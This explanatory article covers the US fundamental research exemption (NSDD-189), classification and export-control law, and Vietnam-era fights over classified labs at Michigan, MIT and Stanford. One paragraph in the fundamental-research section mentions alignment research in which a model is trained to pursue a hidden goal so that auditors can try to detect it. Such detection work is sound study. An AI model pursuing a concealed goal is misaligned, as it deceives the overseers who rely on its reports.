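# The fundamental research exemption and classified research at universities

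## How the government can restrict university research

Professors in the United States usually publish what they discover, and students of any nationality may work beside them. President Ronald Reagan made that custom federal policy on September 21, 1985, in a directive titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, commonly called NSDD-189. Under the directive, research whose results scientists ordinarily share stays unrestricted unless the government classifies it. Universities call this the fundamental research exemption. The exemption affects when the government may stop a professor from publishing or a foreign student from joining a project.

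The government seldom restricts university research by direct order. The First Amendment leaves officials little room to forbid a private citizen to publish, so they rely mainly on narrower powers. They can classify information that the government owns or controls, require a license before anyone shares certain technology with a foreigner, and attach conditions to research funding. Different agencies hold these powers, and a project not covered by one can still be subject to another.

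### Classification

The government classifies information by formally marking it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, after which only approved people may see it. For example, an engineering professor who measures the noise of a submarine hull under a classified Navy contract may show her results only to colleagues with security clearances.

The president sets the classification rules by executive order. The version now in force is *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009). The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the unit of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, relied on it in a notice of August 3, 2026, about which agencies may keep records secret for more than 25 years (ISOO, 2026).

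Few people can classify anything in the first instance. The power belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and officials to whom these people delegate it in writing. Universities and professors do not have it. An official who does have it must satisfy four conditions:

- The official must hold the authority to classify at the level in question.
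- The government must own the information, control it, or have produced it or had someone produce it on its behalf.
- The information must fall into one of eight categories.
- The official must expect that a leak would damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

The expected damage fixes the level: plain damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

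The eight categories exclude very little of a science faculty's work. One covers scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and others cover weapons systems, cryptology and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. The condition about ownership and control protects universities far more than the categories do. Suppose a mathematician funded only by her university finds a fast way to break a common cipher. Cryptology is on the list, and an official could easily describe the damage disclosure would cause. But the government does not own the result, did not commission it and has no control over it, so nobody can classify it under the order.

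Federally funded research is a harder case because Obama's executive order does not define "control." A contract suggests government control more than a grant does, since the agency is buying a result for itself rather than supporting someone else's work. But the order does anticipate that grantees will sometimes produce information that needs to be classified. A grantee who believes she has done so must protect the information and promptly send it to the agency with the relevant expertise, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Because this procedure depends on the researcher's own judgment, it misses findings she does not recognize as dangerous. NSDD-189 separately requires agencies to consider classification before making an award and to review their awards periodically.

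Obama also forbade officials to classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". This gives universities limited protection. It covers only basic research, and the official who wants to classify the information also judges whether it is clearly related to national security. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. People with authorized access to the information can challenge its classification status within the government and appeal to an interagency panel, but a professor without that access cannot.

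Much therefore depends on the restraint of individual officials. They must leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, and they face sanctions if they classify in breach of the order. Government complaints suggest that these rules do not restrain them enough. ExecutiveGov, in *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, reported on an August 2026 Air Force notice that described high error rates and frequent overclassification among hundreds of officials with classification authority. The Public Interest Declassification Board made overclassification one of the main subjects of its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). Both sources concern the government's own records, so they are evidence of how officials classify but do not show how often officials classify a professor's paper.

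Material based on classified information is also classified. A graduate student who summarizes a classified report must put the report's classification markings on her own draft. Officials may also classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something that they don't reveal separately. An official who cannot set an earlier release date marks the information to stay classified for ten years, or for up to 25 if its sensitivity requires it, which is longer than most doctoral students can wait to publish a thesis.

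Access to classified research requires a clearance. An agency grants one when it decides that it can trust a person with secrets up to a given level, normally after a background investigation. The holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the particular information for her work. With rare exceptions, agencies clear only United States citizens, so a foreign student has almost no chance of joining a classified project. The work usually takes place in a room that the government has approved for classified material, with controlled entry and computers cut off from the public internet.

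The order allows sanctions against contractors and grantees as well as government employees, even for negligent violations. The sanctions range from a reprimand to loss of access to classified information, which would end a professor's project. Prison terms come from statutes, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917, which allows up to ten years for most unauthorized disclosures of national defense information. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it exists.

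### Export control

Export controls are licensing rules for goods, software and technical information that could strengthen a foreign military or a rival state. They affect universities largely through the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. For example, if a company lends a laboratory confidential design data for an advanced jet-engine part, showing that data to a doctoral student from China counts as exporting it to China, and the professor would usually need a license first.

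Three federal departments run the export control system, according to the University of Oregon's guidance for researchers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civil and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, services and technical data, including satellites and spacecraft. The Treasury Department enforces sanctions and embargoes, which can even limit the teaching a university offers to people in certain countries.

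Export controls can apply to an unclassified drawing, and a researcher can break the law by sharing a document that carries no marking. However, the EAR and the ITAR exclude the results of fundamental research, though their tests differ in detail. The University of Oregon says most university research qualifies, but it still asks for a formal, documented determination and tells departments not to make the judgment on their own.

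That caution is sensible because the exemption covers the results of research, but not everything used to produce them. The laboratory with the jet-engine data may be free to publish its own findings on how metal fatigues. The company's file stays controlled regardless of what the laboratory publishes, and some laboratory equipment may be controlled too.

BIS's *Penalties* lists a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation of the EAR. Without prosecution, the bureau can impose a civil penalty of $374,474 per violation (as of January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also bar a person or institution from taking part in exports, and anyone who then joins the barred party in an export transaction breaks the law. Willful violations of the ITAR carry the same criminal maximum. In *22 C.F.R. § 127.10*, the Department of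 State set the civil maximum at $1.2 million or twice the transaction's value, and it has since raised the dollar figure for inflation.

### Conditions on the money

Whoever pays for research can set terms, which a university accepts by signing the agreement. The sponsor may be a federal agency, or a defense company that hires the university for part of the work on a federal contract. The sponsor of a drone navigation study, for example, might insist on approving every paper before it is submitted. Lawyers in the field call this a publication restriction. Another clause, usually called a foreign national restriction, limits which nationalities may work on the project.

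Such terms can cover almost anything the two sides agree to in writing, including foreign partners and data storage. An agency can also change its terms while projects are under way. In May 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, announced that it would no longer approve requests to add a foreign component to an ongoing project, according to the University of Oregon. A biologist halfway through a grant could no longer add a laboratory in Toronto, even if the research was unclassified and required no export license. In July the agency described a new process for funding foreign partners.

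Under NSDD-189, federal agencies may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for it. This protection applies only to work that counts as fundamental research. An agency can treat a project as something else, and a university that lets a sponsor veto its papers has largely accepted that the project is not fundamental research. Accepting a veto can also end the project's exemption under the export rules, because the researchers are no longer free to share their results. A foreign student may then need a license to join the project.

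The penalties for breaching an award's terms are mostly financial. An agency can withhold payment or terminate the award. In serious cases it can debar the university, excluding it from new awards across the federal government. These are general tools of federal contracting, and presidents also use them to enforce duties unrelated to science. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) lists termination, suspension and debarment as the penalties in a November 2026 order on what contractors may hand over to Congress. A researcher does not go to prison merely for breaking a publication clause, but she may if she lied to the agency to get the money.

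### What "fundamental" means

In everyday English "fundamental research" and "basic research" sound like the same thing. In this area of policy they are different.

"Basic" and "applied" describe the purpose of research. Basic research seeks knowledge with no particular use in mind, and applied research pursues a practical aim. "Proprietary", "classified" and "fundamental" describe who may see the results. A company keeps the results of proprietary research to itself for commercial reasons, and the government restricts classified results to people with clearances. *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* defines fundamental research as basic *and applied* research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development,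 design and production.

A civil engineer who tests concrete for highway bridges and publishes her measurements is doing fundamental research, even though none of it is theoretical. A mathematician at an intelligence agency who proves a theorem about prime numbers and keeps it secret is doing basic research that is not fundamental. If he had proved the same theorem at a university and sent it to a journal, the work would have been both basic and fundamental.

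This definition depends heavily on the word "ordinarily", which refers to what researchers normally do with results of a certain kind. A finding therefore does not lose its status because its author has not published it yet. The definition works well in fields with settled publishing customs, but gives less guidance where people publish some of their results and keep the rest secret for commercial advantage.

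Reagan's policy, NSDD-189, favors openness for fundamental research, which includes applied work like the bridge engineer's. Obama's ban on classification covers only basic research, so it does not protect her results. If the government controlled them and an official could describe the harm from releasing them, NSDD-189 would not prevent officials from classifying them, because it names classification as the proper means of control.

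Research on artificial intelligence crosses these categories. Alignment research, for example, aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. A university group might train a language model to pursue a hidden goal, then test whether a second group can discover the goal by questioning the model and examining its internal computations. Some alignment research is pure mathematics and much of it is practical engineering, but neither description determines whether the work counts as fundamental.

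## Classified laboratories on campus and the Vietnam-era fights, 1940–1973

For a generation before Reagan's directive, NSDD-189, several leading American universities ran laboratories in which most of the work was secret. Between 1969 and 1973, many of them gave up those laboratories or stopped taking classified contracts after students and professors who opposed the Vietnam War protested against them. NSDD-189 treats open research as the norm on campus. At Michigan, MIT and Stanford, that norm was partly a result of these protests, although much less of the military work stopped than the protesters had wanted.

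### What each side gained

Putting a classified laboratory at a university was a novel idea in 1940, but it became common after 1945. In 1940 the government chose the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as the site of a laboratory to develop microwave radar. Officials named it the Radiation Laboratory to hide its purpose. It began with 50 people in 10,000 square feet. By the end of the Second World War it had nearly 4,000 people and a budget of $13 million a year, according to *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), an MIT faculty committee's report on secrecy in research. The FBI investigated staff members before they received clearances, and all their work was secret.

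The government wanted scientists who might have refused a job in a federal weapons laboratory. A university post carried more prestige and seemed to offer more independence, as the historian Rohde (2026) explains in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, a brief critical of the computing center that the University of Michigan plans with Los Alamos. In practice, the university laboratories depended on agency money and did what the agencies asked. Henry Smyth, a physicist on the Atomic Energy Commission, said they gave the government "secrecy, and big groups of scientists who will take orders."

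The universities got money, expensive equipment and access to classified knowledge, which helped them recruit. By 1949 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied 96 percent of federal research money for the physical sciences and engineering on campuses, so a physics department that disliked military sponsors had few civilian alternatives.

Some university presidents had misgivings from the beginning. When the Air Force asked MIT for an air-defense laboratory in 1950, MIT president James Killian worried about the problems it would bring to an educational institution. He agreed that MIT would run the laboratory but put it near an airfield in Bedford, Massachusetts, because space in Cambridge was short and he thought MIT should not do classified research on its main campus. The new facility became Lincoln Laboratory, and MIT moved classified work there from the successor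 to the Radiation Laboratory.

MIT's other big military laboratory, the Instrumentation Laboratory, stayed in Cambridge. Charles Stark Draper and his engineers designed guidance systems for ballistic missiles there. Until the late 1960s, one officer had the job of declassifying student theses. Howard Johnson, who became MIT's president in 1966, later recalled being surprised to learn that some theses were classified.

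### Michigan

During World War II, University of Michigan professors worked on more than thirty classified contracts in their own campus laboratories. Afterwards the university wanted to keep the contracts but separate them from teaching. In 1946 the federal government sold the university a bomber plant at Willow Run airport, about fifteen miles from downtown Ann Arbor. The price was $1, on the understanding that the university would do military research there. The university owned and operated the Willow Run Laboratories, which did only defense work and whose scientists could not join the faculty.

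University of Michigan researchers helped develop BOMARC, a missile for shooting down bombers. From 1953 they also ran Project Michigan, an Army program to find enemy forces with radar, infrared and other sensors. A former director of the project told The Michigan Daily, the student newspaper, that the Army had spent $70 million on it over 13 years and had never made a better investment.

Keeping the laboratories away from campus created a different problem. Their director complained in 1949 that they contributed nothing to education, and staff morale was low. In the 1950s the university's leaders asked a committee of science and engineering professors whether Michigan should be doing this work at all, including whether a university should take on research that its faculty would not ordinarily choose, or hire people for technical skills that its students would never learn from them. According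 to Rohde, the committee could not "agree on any basic justification" for Michigan's part in such applied weapons research. It briefly considered ending the university's involvement but decided that the money was too good to give up. The BOMARC contract alone was worth $9 million in 1956, or about $112 million today.

These professors objected that the work had little to do with a university's purpose. They were not antiwar activists, and they reached this view about a decade before the big Vietnam protests. Their objection weakens a common defense of the laboratories, that the opposition came from politics outside the university and would pass with the war.

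The committee tried to solve the problem by drawing the laboratories closer to the faculty. It set aside $250,000 of Project Michigan's money for professors to do "basic research in fields having possible applications to combat surveillance." Grants went to physicists, mathematicians and engineers, and also to psychologists and philosophers, who reworked their theories of cognition and logic to suit a surveillance program. Defense officials called this habit "painting projects blue." The grants gave professors a reason to please a weapons laboratory even when their work, such as a philosopher's paper on logic, needed no classification.

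The laboratories' defenders said that a university had a public duty to help solve national security problems and was a better place for the work than a company seeking profits. They also said Michigan would fall behind its rivals if it refused. The Vietnam War made these arguments less persuasive. Willow Run's acoustic and seismic sensors helped American forces detect guerrillas, and some of its staff went to Vietnam and Thailand to assist the troops.

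Protests began around 1967. In an exposé from this period, The Michigan Daily described a classified symposium on counterinsurgency that Willow Run scientists had helped organize for 300 to 400 people. George Zissis, the physicist who arranged the program, said he had looked for someone to give a paper on ending the conflict in Vietnam, "but no one would do it." University president Harlan Hatcher told the public that a Pentagon observatory in Hawaii studied "space vehicles in flight." Staff at Willow Run all knew that it tracked missiles, and they joked about its peaceful uses.

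In 1968 the University of Michigan's faculty Senate and its governing board, the Regents, adopted two restrictions on research contracts. The university would accept no contract for research "the specific purpose of which is to destroy human life or incapacitate human beings." It would also refuse contracts that let an outsider approve publications, unless the research promised a significant contribution to knowledge. A faculty committee would examine each classified proposal.

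Rohde writes that Willow Run's contracts did not meet this standard, but the university kept accepting them. Using confidential minutes, Chudwin (1971) reported in *Classified research* that the committee had rejected only three proposals in about three years. In December 1970 it considered a plan to make American military vehicles harder for an enemy to detect. One member, Michael Knox, objected that this would make weapons more effective. Others replied that the project was at least one step removed from any weapon, and that nobody could cleanly separate military from civilian knowledge. The committee approved the project eight to one, with two abstentions. The rule excluded work on actual weapons but allowed nearly everything else, because a sensor or a radar jammer hardly ever has killing as its *specific* purpose.

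In February 1971 Knox proposed that Michigan refuse all Defense Department projects with classified results. His opponents said the government would lose the expertise of willing researchers, and the university would lose some open research, since most classified projects produced some publishable papers. Supporters thought a ban would pressure sponsors to classify less. The motion failed, nine votes to two. In later statements to the committee, Ralph Hiatt, an engineering professor, suggested that income tax did more for the war than university research did. Arthur French, from the medical school, said reconnaissance research helped warn soldiers, including draftees, of danger.

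About sixty professors joined a sit-in and fast against classified research, and in late 1971 the Senate Assembly, the faculty's representative body, voted for a ban on federal research that would be classified for any length of time. President Robben Fleming and several Regents objected. They wanted special terms for Willow Run and asked why the policy did not address companies that also kept results secret.

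In January 1972, the faculty responded with a rule that covered both public and private contracts. According to Robinson (1972), in *The big 'U' and the big war*, the university would accept no contract that restricted publication of the results for more than a year. The one-year allowance gave companies time to secure patents. Because the government never promised a date for declassifying anything, the rule would have excluded all federal classified work.

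The Regents rejected the proposed policy in February. They had earlier asked for a policy on proprietary research, but now asked for one that covered only federal classified work. In March they approved a version that did not restrict company research and exempted Willow Run. Some professors were angry enough to consider collective bargaining.

Of the rules that came out of these fights, the faculty's plan is the closest to the later federal definition of fundamental research. A professor could apply it by reading the contract, without having to guess whether a result would help to kill someone. The Regents kept that test for government sponsors but not for corporate ones. NSDD-189 differs from both because it leaves universities free to do proprietary work but does not count that work as fundamental research.

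The exemption for Willow Run mattered because the laboratories held 88 percent of the university's classified projects, according to The Michigan Daily's *Research proposal* (1971). By then Fleming wanted to separate them from the university. An earlier deal to hand them to the Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit research organization, had collapsed after a change in tax law. Separation would affect few faculty careers, since only seven of the laboratories' 119 professional employees held professorships. William Brown, the laboratories' director, liked the idea because it would let him pay higher salaries, accept any project he wanted and avoid review committees whose delays had lost him contracts.

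The Regents ended the university's tie to the Willow Run Laboratories in 1972. In January 1973 the laboratories became a nonprofit corporation, the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan (ERIM).

### MIT

In 1956 and again in 1963, MIT discussed changing or ending its relationship with its two big laboratories, but it did neither. In early 1969 the Instrumentation Laboratory employed more than 2,000 people. Half of them worked for NASA, mainly on the guidance system that would take Apollo 11 to the moon that July. The protesters were more interested in Poseidon, a submarine missile that could carry several nuclear warheads to different targets. They said it would speed up the arms race.

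On March 4, 1969, students and professors stopped their research for a day to discuss the misuse of science. The organizers wanted scientists to turn from military technology to environmental and social problems. Some of them formed the Science Action Coordinating Committee, which opposed weapons work but rejected violence. When students planned to march on the Instrumentation Laboratory in April, Draper came out to meet them and invited a group to lunch, and the march turned into an outdoor argument.

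On April 21 the activists asked MIT's President Johnson to suspend all weapons research. He refused and appointed a panel led by William Pounds, the dean of the business school. Its 22 members included students, professors and two representatives of the Instrumentation Laboratory. While the panel worked, MIT accepted no new classified projects but let existing military ones continue. *Draper at 25*, the laboratory's own history (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag 1998), recounts that Draper called the panel an "inquisition." David Hoag, a co-author of the history, sat on the panel for the laboratory.

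All members of the Pounds panel thought the Poseidon missile had moved too far beyond basic research for a university laboratory, according to Time's *Universities*. They split over aircraft that take off and land vertically. Most members defended the project because such aircraft could speed up travel between cities and the engineers were nowhere near a production model. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that governments would use them mainly to put down insurgencies. More facts about the aircraft would not have settled the disagreement, because Chomsky judged the research by its likely use while the majority judged it largely by its distance from a finished product.

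In its final report, in October 1969, the panel recommended keeping both laboratories. It wanted more civilian projects, closer contact with students and a serious effort to reduce classification. Many of the activists also wanted MIT to keep the laboratories. They argued that if MIT let the Instrumentation Laboratory go, its engineers would carry on designing missile guidance under another name. If MIT still owned the laboratory, it could redirect it to peaceful work.

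The executive committee of MIT's governing board took a narrower course, barring new work on systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons" while allowing research that advanced technology with defense uses. Draper retired as director and challenged the decision, The Harvard Crimson reported in *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969). Johnson told the faculty that the laboratory's contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance would not be renewed. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that he also warned that MIT might have to cut its ties with the laboratories if it could not find the money to change their work. The Pentagon supplied a large part of the laboratories' research funds.

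In early November activists blocked the way to Johnson's office and tried to close the Instrumentation Laboratory, but police cleared the streets and the laboratory was open again by 9:45 a.m. A new committee under the chemist John Sheehan, which people called the "Morals Committee," began checking every research proposal from the two laboratories against the board's policy. It held up a proposal to design the guidance system for the Trident missile, work that the Instrumentation Laboratory considered essential to its future.

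Johnson announced in May 1970 that MIT would keep Lincoln Laboratory and divest the Instrumentation Laboratory, which it had renamed for Draper in January. Lincoln complied with the rule against operational weapons, but the Draper Laboratory did not. Its engineers designed complete guidance systems, built prototypes for flight tests and approved the drawings from which the Navy bought production models. The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* described Lincoln's work as broader development.

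MIT had decided against designing weapons for deployment, but it continued to manage Lincoln, a classified laboratory, at a distance from its students, roughly as Killian had intended in the early 1950s. Secrecy was therefore not the deciding factor, and MIT's decision is weak evidence that universities had concluded that classified research was incompatible with their mission, although Rohde lists MIT among those that separated from their defense laboratories for that reason. Professors on the Cambridge campus did make some decisions about secrecy. Faculty at the Center for International Studies concluded that classified social science had harmful consequences and phased it out, and in 1972 the center dismantled its last room for classified files.

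Divesting the Draper Laboratory took three more years. A task force considered selling it to its employees or to a defense contractor before choosing to make it an independent nonprofit corporation, which it became on July 1, 1973.

### Stanford, Columbia and Cornell

At Stanford the argument began in 1966, when the university admitted that its Electronics Laboratories had studied electronic surveillance for the CIA for eight years. The laboratories also held classified contracts from the armed services. Fifty students and professors picketed the administration, saying that secret research violated academic freedom.

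Frederick Terman and William Rambo, two of the engineers who had built up the program, replied that professors' academic freedom to choose their own research included the freedom to choose classified research. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, quotes Terman's complaint that Harvard publicly banned classified projects while its professors pursued them as consultants or through MIT: "Some would call this hypocrisy, others expediency." Rambo added that hardly anything was really secret. Virtually all the faculty involved and a third of the students held clearances.

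A faculty subcommittee largely agreed with them in 1967. It found little evidence that secrecy had harmed academic values, and it considered it paternalistic to keep students off classified contracts. But Rambo's figures also weaken his case, because if a third of the students had clearances, two-thirds did not and could not read or check all the work of their own department. Neither side could settle the question by appealing to academic freedom in general, since a professor's freedom to choose secret research limits what his colleagues and students are free to learn from him.

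The bigger target was the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a nonprofit the university created in 1946 to do contract research for businesses. Business clients did not pay enough, so SRI turned to the military. By 1968 it had 1,500 professional staff, compared with 1,000 university faculty, and annual contract revenues of $64 million. Its projects included counterinsurgency surveillance in Thailand and work on chemical weapons.

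On April 3, 1969, opponents of the war formed a coalition, later known as the April Third Movement. They demanded that Stanford and SRI end all classified research, as well as any research on chemical warfare and counterinsurgency, whether or not it was classified. Six days later they seized the Applied Electronics Laboratory and held it for nine days. They used its print shop to publish exposés and their own research guidelines, which called for Stanford and SRI to become centers of research for peaceful purposes. Altenberg's *A3M (April Third Movement), Stanford University* includes a copy of the guidelines.

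The occupiers left when President Kenneth Pitzer threatened to suspend them. The engineering dean, Joseph Pettit, then announced that his school would take no more classified contracts, hoping to prevent a harsher rule. On April 24 the academic senate adopted guidelines that effectively banned classified research on campus. Rambo described the mood as "near hysteria." About $2 million of the Electronics Laboratories' contracts no longer qualified under the guidelines.

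SRI's future was up to the trustees. A committee of students and faculty had recommended selling it with covenants against "morally offensive" research such as chemical weapons, while a minority wanted Stanford to take control and convert it to other work. SRI's employees disliked both plans. On May 13 the trustees decided to separate SRI from Stanford without restrictions, arguing that limits would cripple a first-rate research organization. Students blocked streets around an SRI building in protest, and police arrested sixteen people.

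SRI agreed to buy its independence from Stanford on easy terms, paying 1 percent of its gross revenue each year up to a total of $25 million. At its 1969 revenue of $58 million, that meant $580,000 a year for about 43 years. Stanford gave up control of SRI's research but kept a small financial interest in its growth.

Columbia, Cornell and the University of Chicago also separated from defense laboratories. Columbia's Electronics Research Laboratories became the independent Riverside Research Institute in 1967, and the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory became a company named Calspan in 1972. Protest at Columbia also influenced other campuses, including Stanford, where the acting president had set up the committee on SRI with the success of Students for a Democratic Society at Columbia in mind.

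### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress took up a different concern about military research at the same time. Senator Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, thought the Pentagon was paying for science unrelated to defense. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which became known as the Mansfield Amendment, barred the Defense Department from funding any research in fiscal 1970 that lacked a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation."

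The amendment did not mention classification. It barred the Pentagon from funding research without a military purpose, so a secret contract for missile guidance easily qualified, while an open grant for pure mathematics might not. This requirement conflicted with the aims of campus protesters, who were trying to remove military purposes from university research. Universities that had given up secret work were more exposed to cuts. The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) noted that most of Harvard's $4.2 million in defense contracts paid for pure research. Read literally, the provision would end most of those grants, but the newspaper doubted that this would happen.

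Physics Today (1970) reported that Senator Mansfield had said the Pentagon spent $400 million a year on research unconnected to its mission. Defense officials disputed this, saying that the figure was their total for relatively basic research and that much of it met military needs. *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research*, a 1970 audit that the General Accounting Office made for Mansfield, found that the military services reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434. Of those, 220 had fiscal 1970 money, totaling $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of the research budget. These figures include research done outside universities. They also understate the long-run loss, because most projects ran for years. The Air Force's 72 disqualified projects had received nearly $19 million in earlier years.

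The Pentagon gave the services no criteria for disqualifying projects, and the results were inconsistent. Navy reviewers first disqualified five of 200 general physics projects, and their superiors raised the number to 47. The Navy also ended a 14-year study of tooth decay on the grounds that most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. Army field offices disqualified 28 projects that had fiscal 1970 money, and headquarters restored half of them. The Advanced Research Projects Agency disqualified none of its own projects.

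Reviewers struggled partly because the same research could look basic or military depending on who described it. Stanford students examined about a hundred defense contracts on their campus and found that professors wrote about broad scientific questions, while sponsors described the same projects by their military uses. Leslie reports that the Army's chief scientist told the students that basic research was "in the eye of the beholder." Section 203 gave everyone a reason to prefer the military description.

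Officials also applied the test to money left over from earlier years, which the law did not require. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) reported that the House had voted to drop the restriction for fiscal 1971 and that Mansfield hoped to restore it. In the fiscal 1971 act, Congress used a softer test for research that contractors ran on their own initiative and charged to the Pentagon, requiring the secretary of defense to see only a "potential relationship" to a military function.

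### Where the work went

Most of the classified work whose fate is known moved to new owners. The Draper Laboratory kept all its government contracts because officials agreed to replace MIT's name with the new corporation's. It won the Trident contract that the Sheehan committee had delayed, and the Navy deployed the missile with Draper guidance in 1979. Morgan and colleagues write that decisions became easier without MIT's hierarchy, and that the laboratory could now charge a fee on its contracts to build up reserves. Theirs is an anniversary history, which is likely to present independence favorably, but the Trident contract also suggests that the divestment did the laboratory no serious harm.

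The Willow Run Laboratories also grew after they left the University of Michigan. ERIM's research budget rose from $7.2 million in its last year at the university to $9.5 million in about 1974, and the military share stayed roughly the same. *Willow Run War Labs Seek County Aid*, an article in the Ann Arbor Sun, reports these figures. The newspaper was hostile to the laboratories, but the figures came from Brown, who had become ERIM's president. Rohde argues that closing Willow Run did not make the country more vulnerable. That may be right, but it can't be inferred from this case, because ERIM continued the research.

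According to Leslie, 25 staff members of one Stanford electronics laboratory left for SRI and took $800,000 in contracts with them, and six others went into business for themselves. If all $800,000 came from the $2 million in contracts that no longer qualified, about two-fifths of that money went to an organization that Stanford was then releasing.

Some of the remaining contracts stayed at Stanford because the Pentagon declassified them. The Michigan Daily found that officials had changed only the classification of some contracts, admitting that their system had been rather arbitrary. They had deleted the sensitive parts of others, usually reducing the funding. Michigan's engineering dean also reported "considerable success" in having projects declassified. Supporters of Knox's motion had predicted that a ban would create pressure to declassify research.

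Two laboratories in Michigan's engineering college had four contracts with classified results, worth about $336,000. Some of the contracts concerned devices that protect aircraft and missiles by confusing enemy radar. Publishing the devices' capabilities and radio frequencies would have shown an enemy how to defeat them. Michigan could not make this work open by changing university policy, so it would have to give the work up or exempt it.

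It is harder to say how much work ended altogether. Michigan's Defense Department funding fell from $12 million a year in the mid-1960s to $3.5 million in fiscal 1974, according to *Military Research*, another article in the Sun. Much of the drop came from Willow Run leaving the university. The article attributes the rest partly to long-term trends in military spending and partly to the protests. Earl Cilley, Stanford's director of research, said in 1971 that some defense agencies had become reluctant to fund even unclassified research there because of local opinion. So the protests probably ended some projects, including unclassified ones, but the surviving figures do not separate these from projects that ended for lack of money.

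The separations changed who took part in the work more than how much was done. ERIM counted 31 Michigan students still working there, and Stoll's *Erim, University To Be Roommates?* identified one tenured Michigan professor with major responsibilities at the institute. The university had said it would not permit such arrangements.

The separation from Michigan also made the research harder for outsiders to monitor. While the university owned Willow Run, officials with security clearances reviewed its contracts and a faculty committee voted on classified proposals. Afterward, ERIM would not release even the titles of its contracts, and the Sun had to get a partial list from the Pentagon. Secrecy also limited ERIM's own civilian researchers. A geographer who used its sensors to survey crops and vegetation said he could not use classified technology for that work and that declassification took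 roughly five to ten years.

The military research that stayed at Michigan was mostly theoretical and largely unclassified. Professors defended it by saying it supported graduate students and left them almost entirely free to publish. A few still had classified contracts because having one allowed a professor to read the secret documents he needed for all his other work. J. A. Nicholls, who studied explosions for the Air Force, said this access was the only reason his project was classified.

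## From the Bucy report to NSDD-189, 1976–1985

By 1973 Michigan, MIT and Stanford had given up most of their classified research or moved it off campus. The next dispute was about the unclassified research that remained, which was openly published. American officials believed that the Soviet Union was using Western technology to build better weapons, and from about 1980 some of them treated unclassified university research as a source of that technology. They tried to restrict it through export rules, visas and contract terms. President Reagan settled the dispute in September 1985 with NSDD-189, which gave the universities most of what they wanted but did not change the export laws.

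### The case for controlling know-how

The argument for new controls began with a study of companies. In the mid-1970s the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of Texas Instruments. *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report, concluded that the government should above all control "design and manufacturing know-how," the practical detail of how to make something. Training a country's engineers to design and build a jet engine gives that country more than selling it one would, because the engineers can go on to make better engines and the training cannot be taken back.

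Bucy's group ranked the ways technology spreads by how actively the owner teaches the buyer. Building a complete factory for a customer ranked near the top, while ordinary product sales usually passed on little current know-how. The group wanted the government to drop controls on products with no direct military importance and concentrate on arrangements that involved teaching. It did not trust buyers' promises to use know-how only for civilian purposes.

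The Bucy report hardly dealt with university research. Its task force, whose members came from industry and government, examined only transfers by industrial firms. They thought applied research mattered in selected fields, but much less than know-how, which was "not likely to be transferred inadvertently."

The Bucy report's reasoning was still awkward for universities. If people learn know-how mainly by working beside those who have it, a foreign doctoral student who spends four years making experimental chips may take home more knowledge of military value than anyone who reads the resulting papers. The report therefore gives little support to restricting publication and somewhat more to limiting who works in certain laboratories, and the government tried both over the next decade.

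### Warnings about Soviet collection

In 1980, under President Carter, the Commerce Department applied its export rules to an open scientific meeting for the first time. The meeting was an American Vacuum Society conference on magnetic bubble memories, a form of computer storage. Five days before it began, according to a later account in Physics Today, the department told the organizers that talking to foreigners in the United States counted as exporting technical data. The society withdrew its invitations to scientists from Hungary, Poland, China and the Soviet Union. Other foreign participants had to sign agreements not to "re-export" what they learned.

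That fall the department warned Cornell University about an Eastern European who planned to visit its electrical engineering department. Cornell would need a license to discuss any government- or industry-sponsored research with the visitor. According to Physics Today, the university thought the restriction would be hard to enforce and unfair to its guest, so it withdrew the invitation.

Reagan's officials gave stronger warnings. In January 1982 Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote that the Soviets exploited scientific exchanges in a "highly orchestrated" effort to gather military technology. Two months later Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, described KGB operations in the West as "a gigantic vacuum cleaner." He listed academics' desire to be free of government regulation among the weaknesses the Soviets exploited. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication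 and National Security* (1982) quotes both men.

The Congressional Research Service (1982) listed "influencing the academic community" among the administration's proposed countermeasures, alongside stronger export controls. The Congressional Research Service (1983) summarized officials' complaints that the Soviets were sending senior experts, some of them from closed military institutes, on exchanges, and that American scientists were giving conference talks without regard for who was in the audience.

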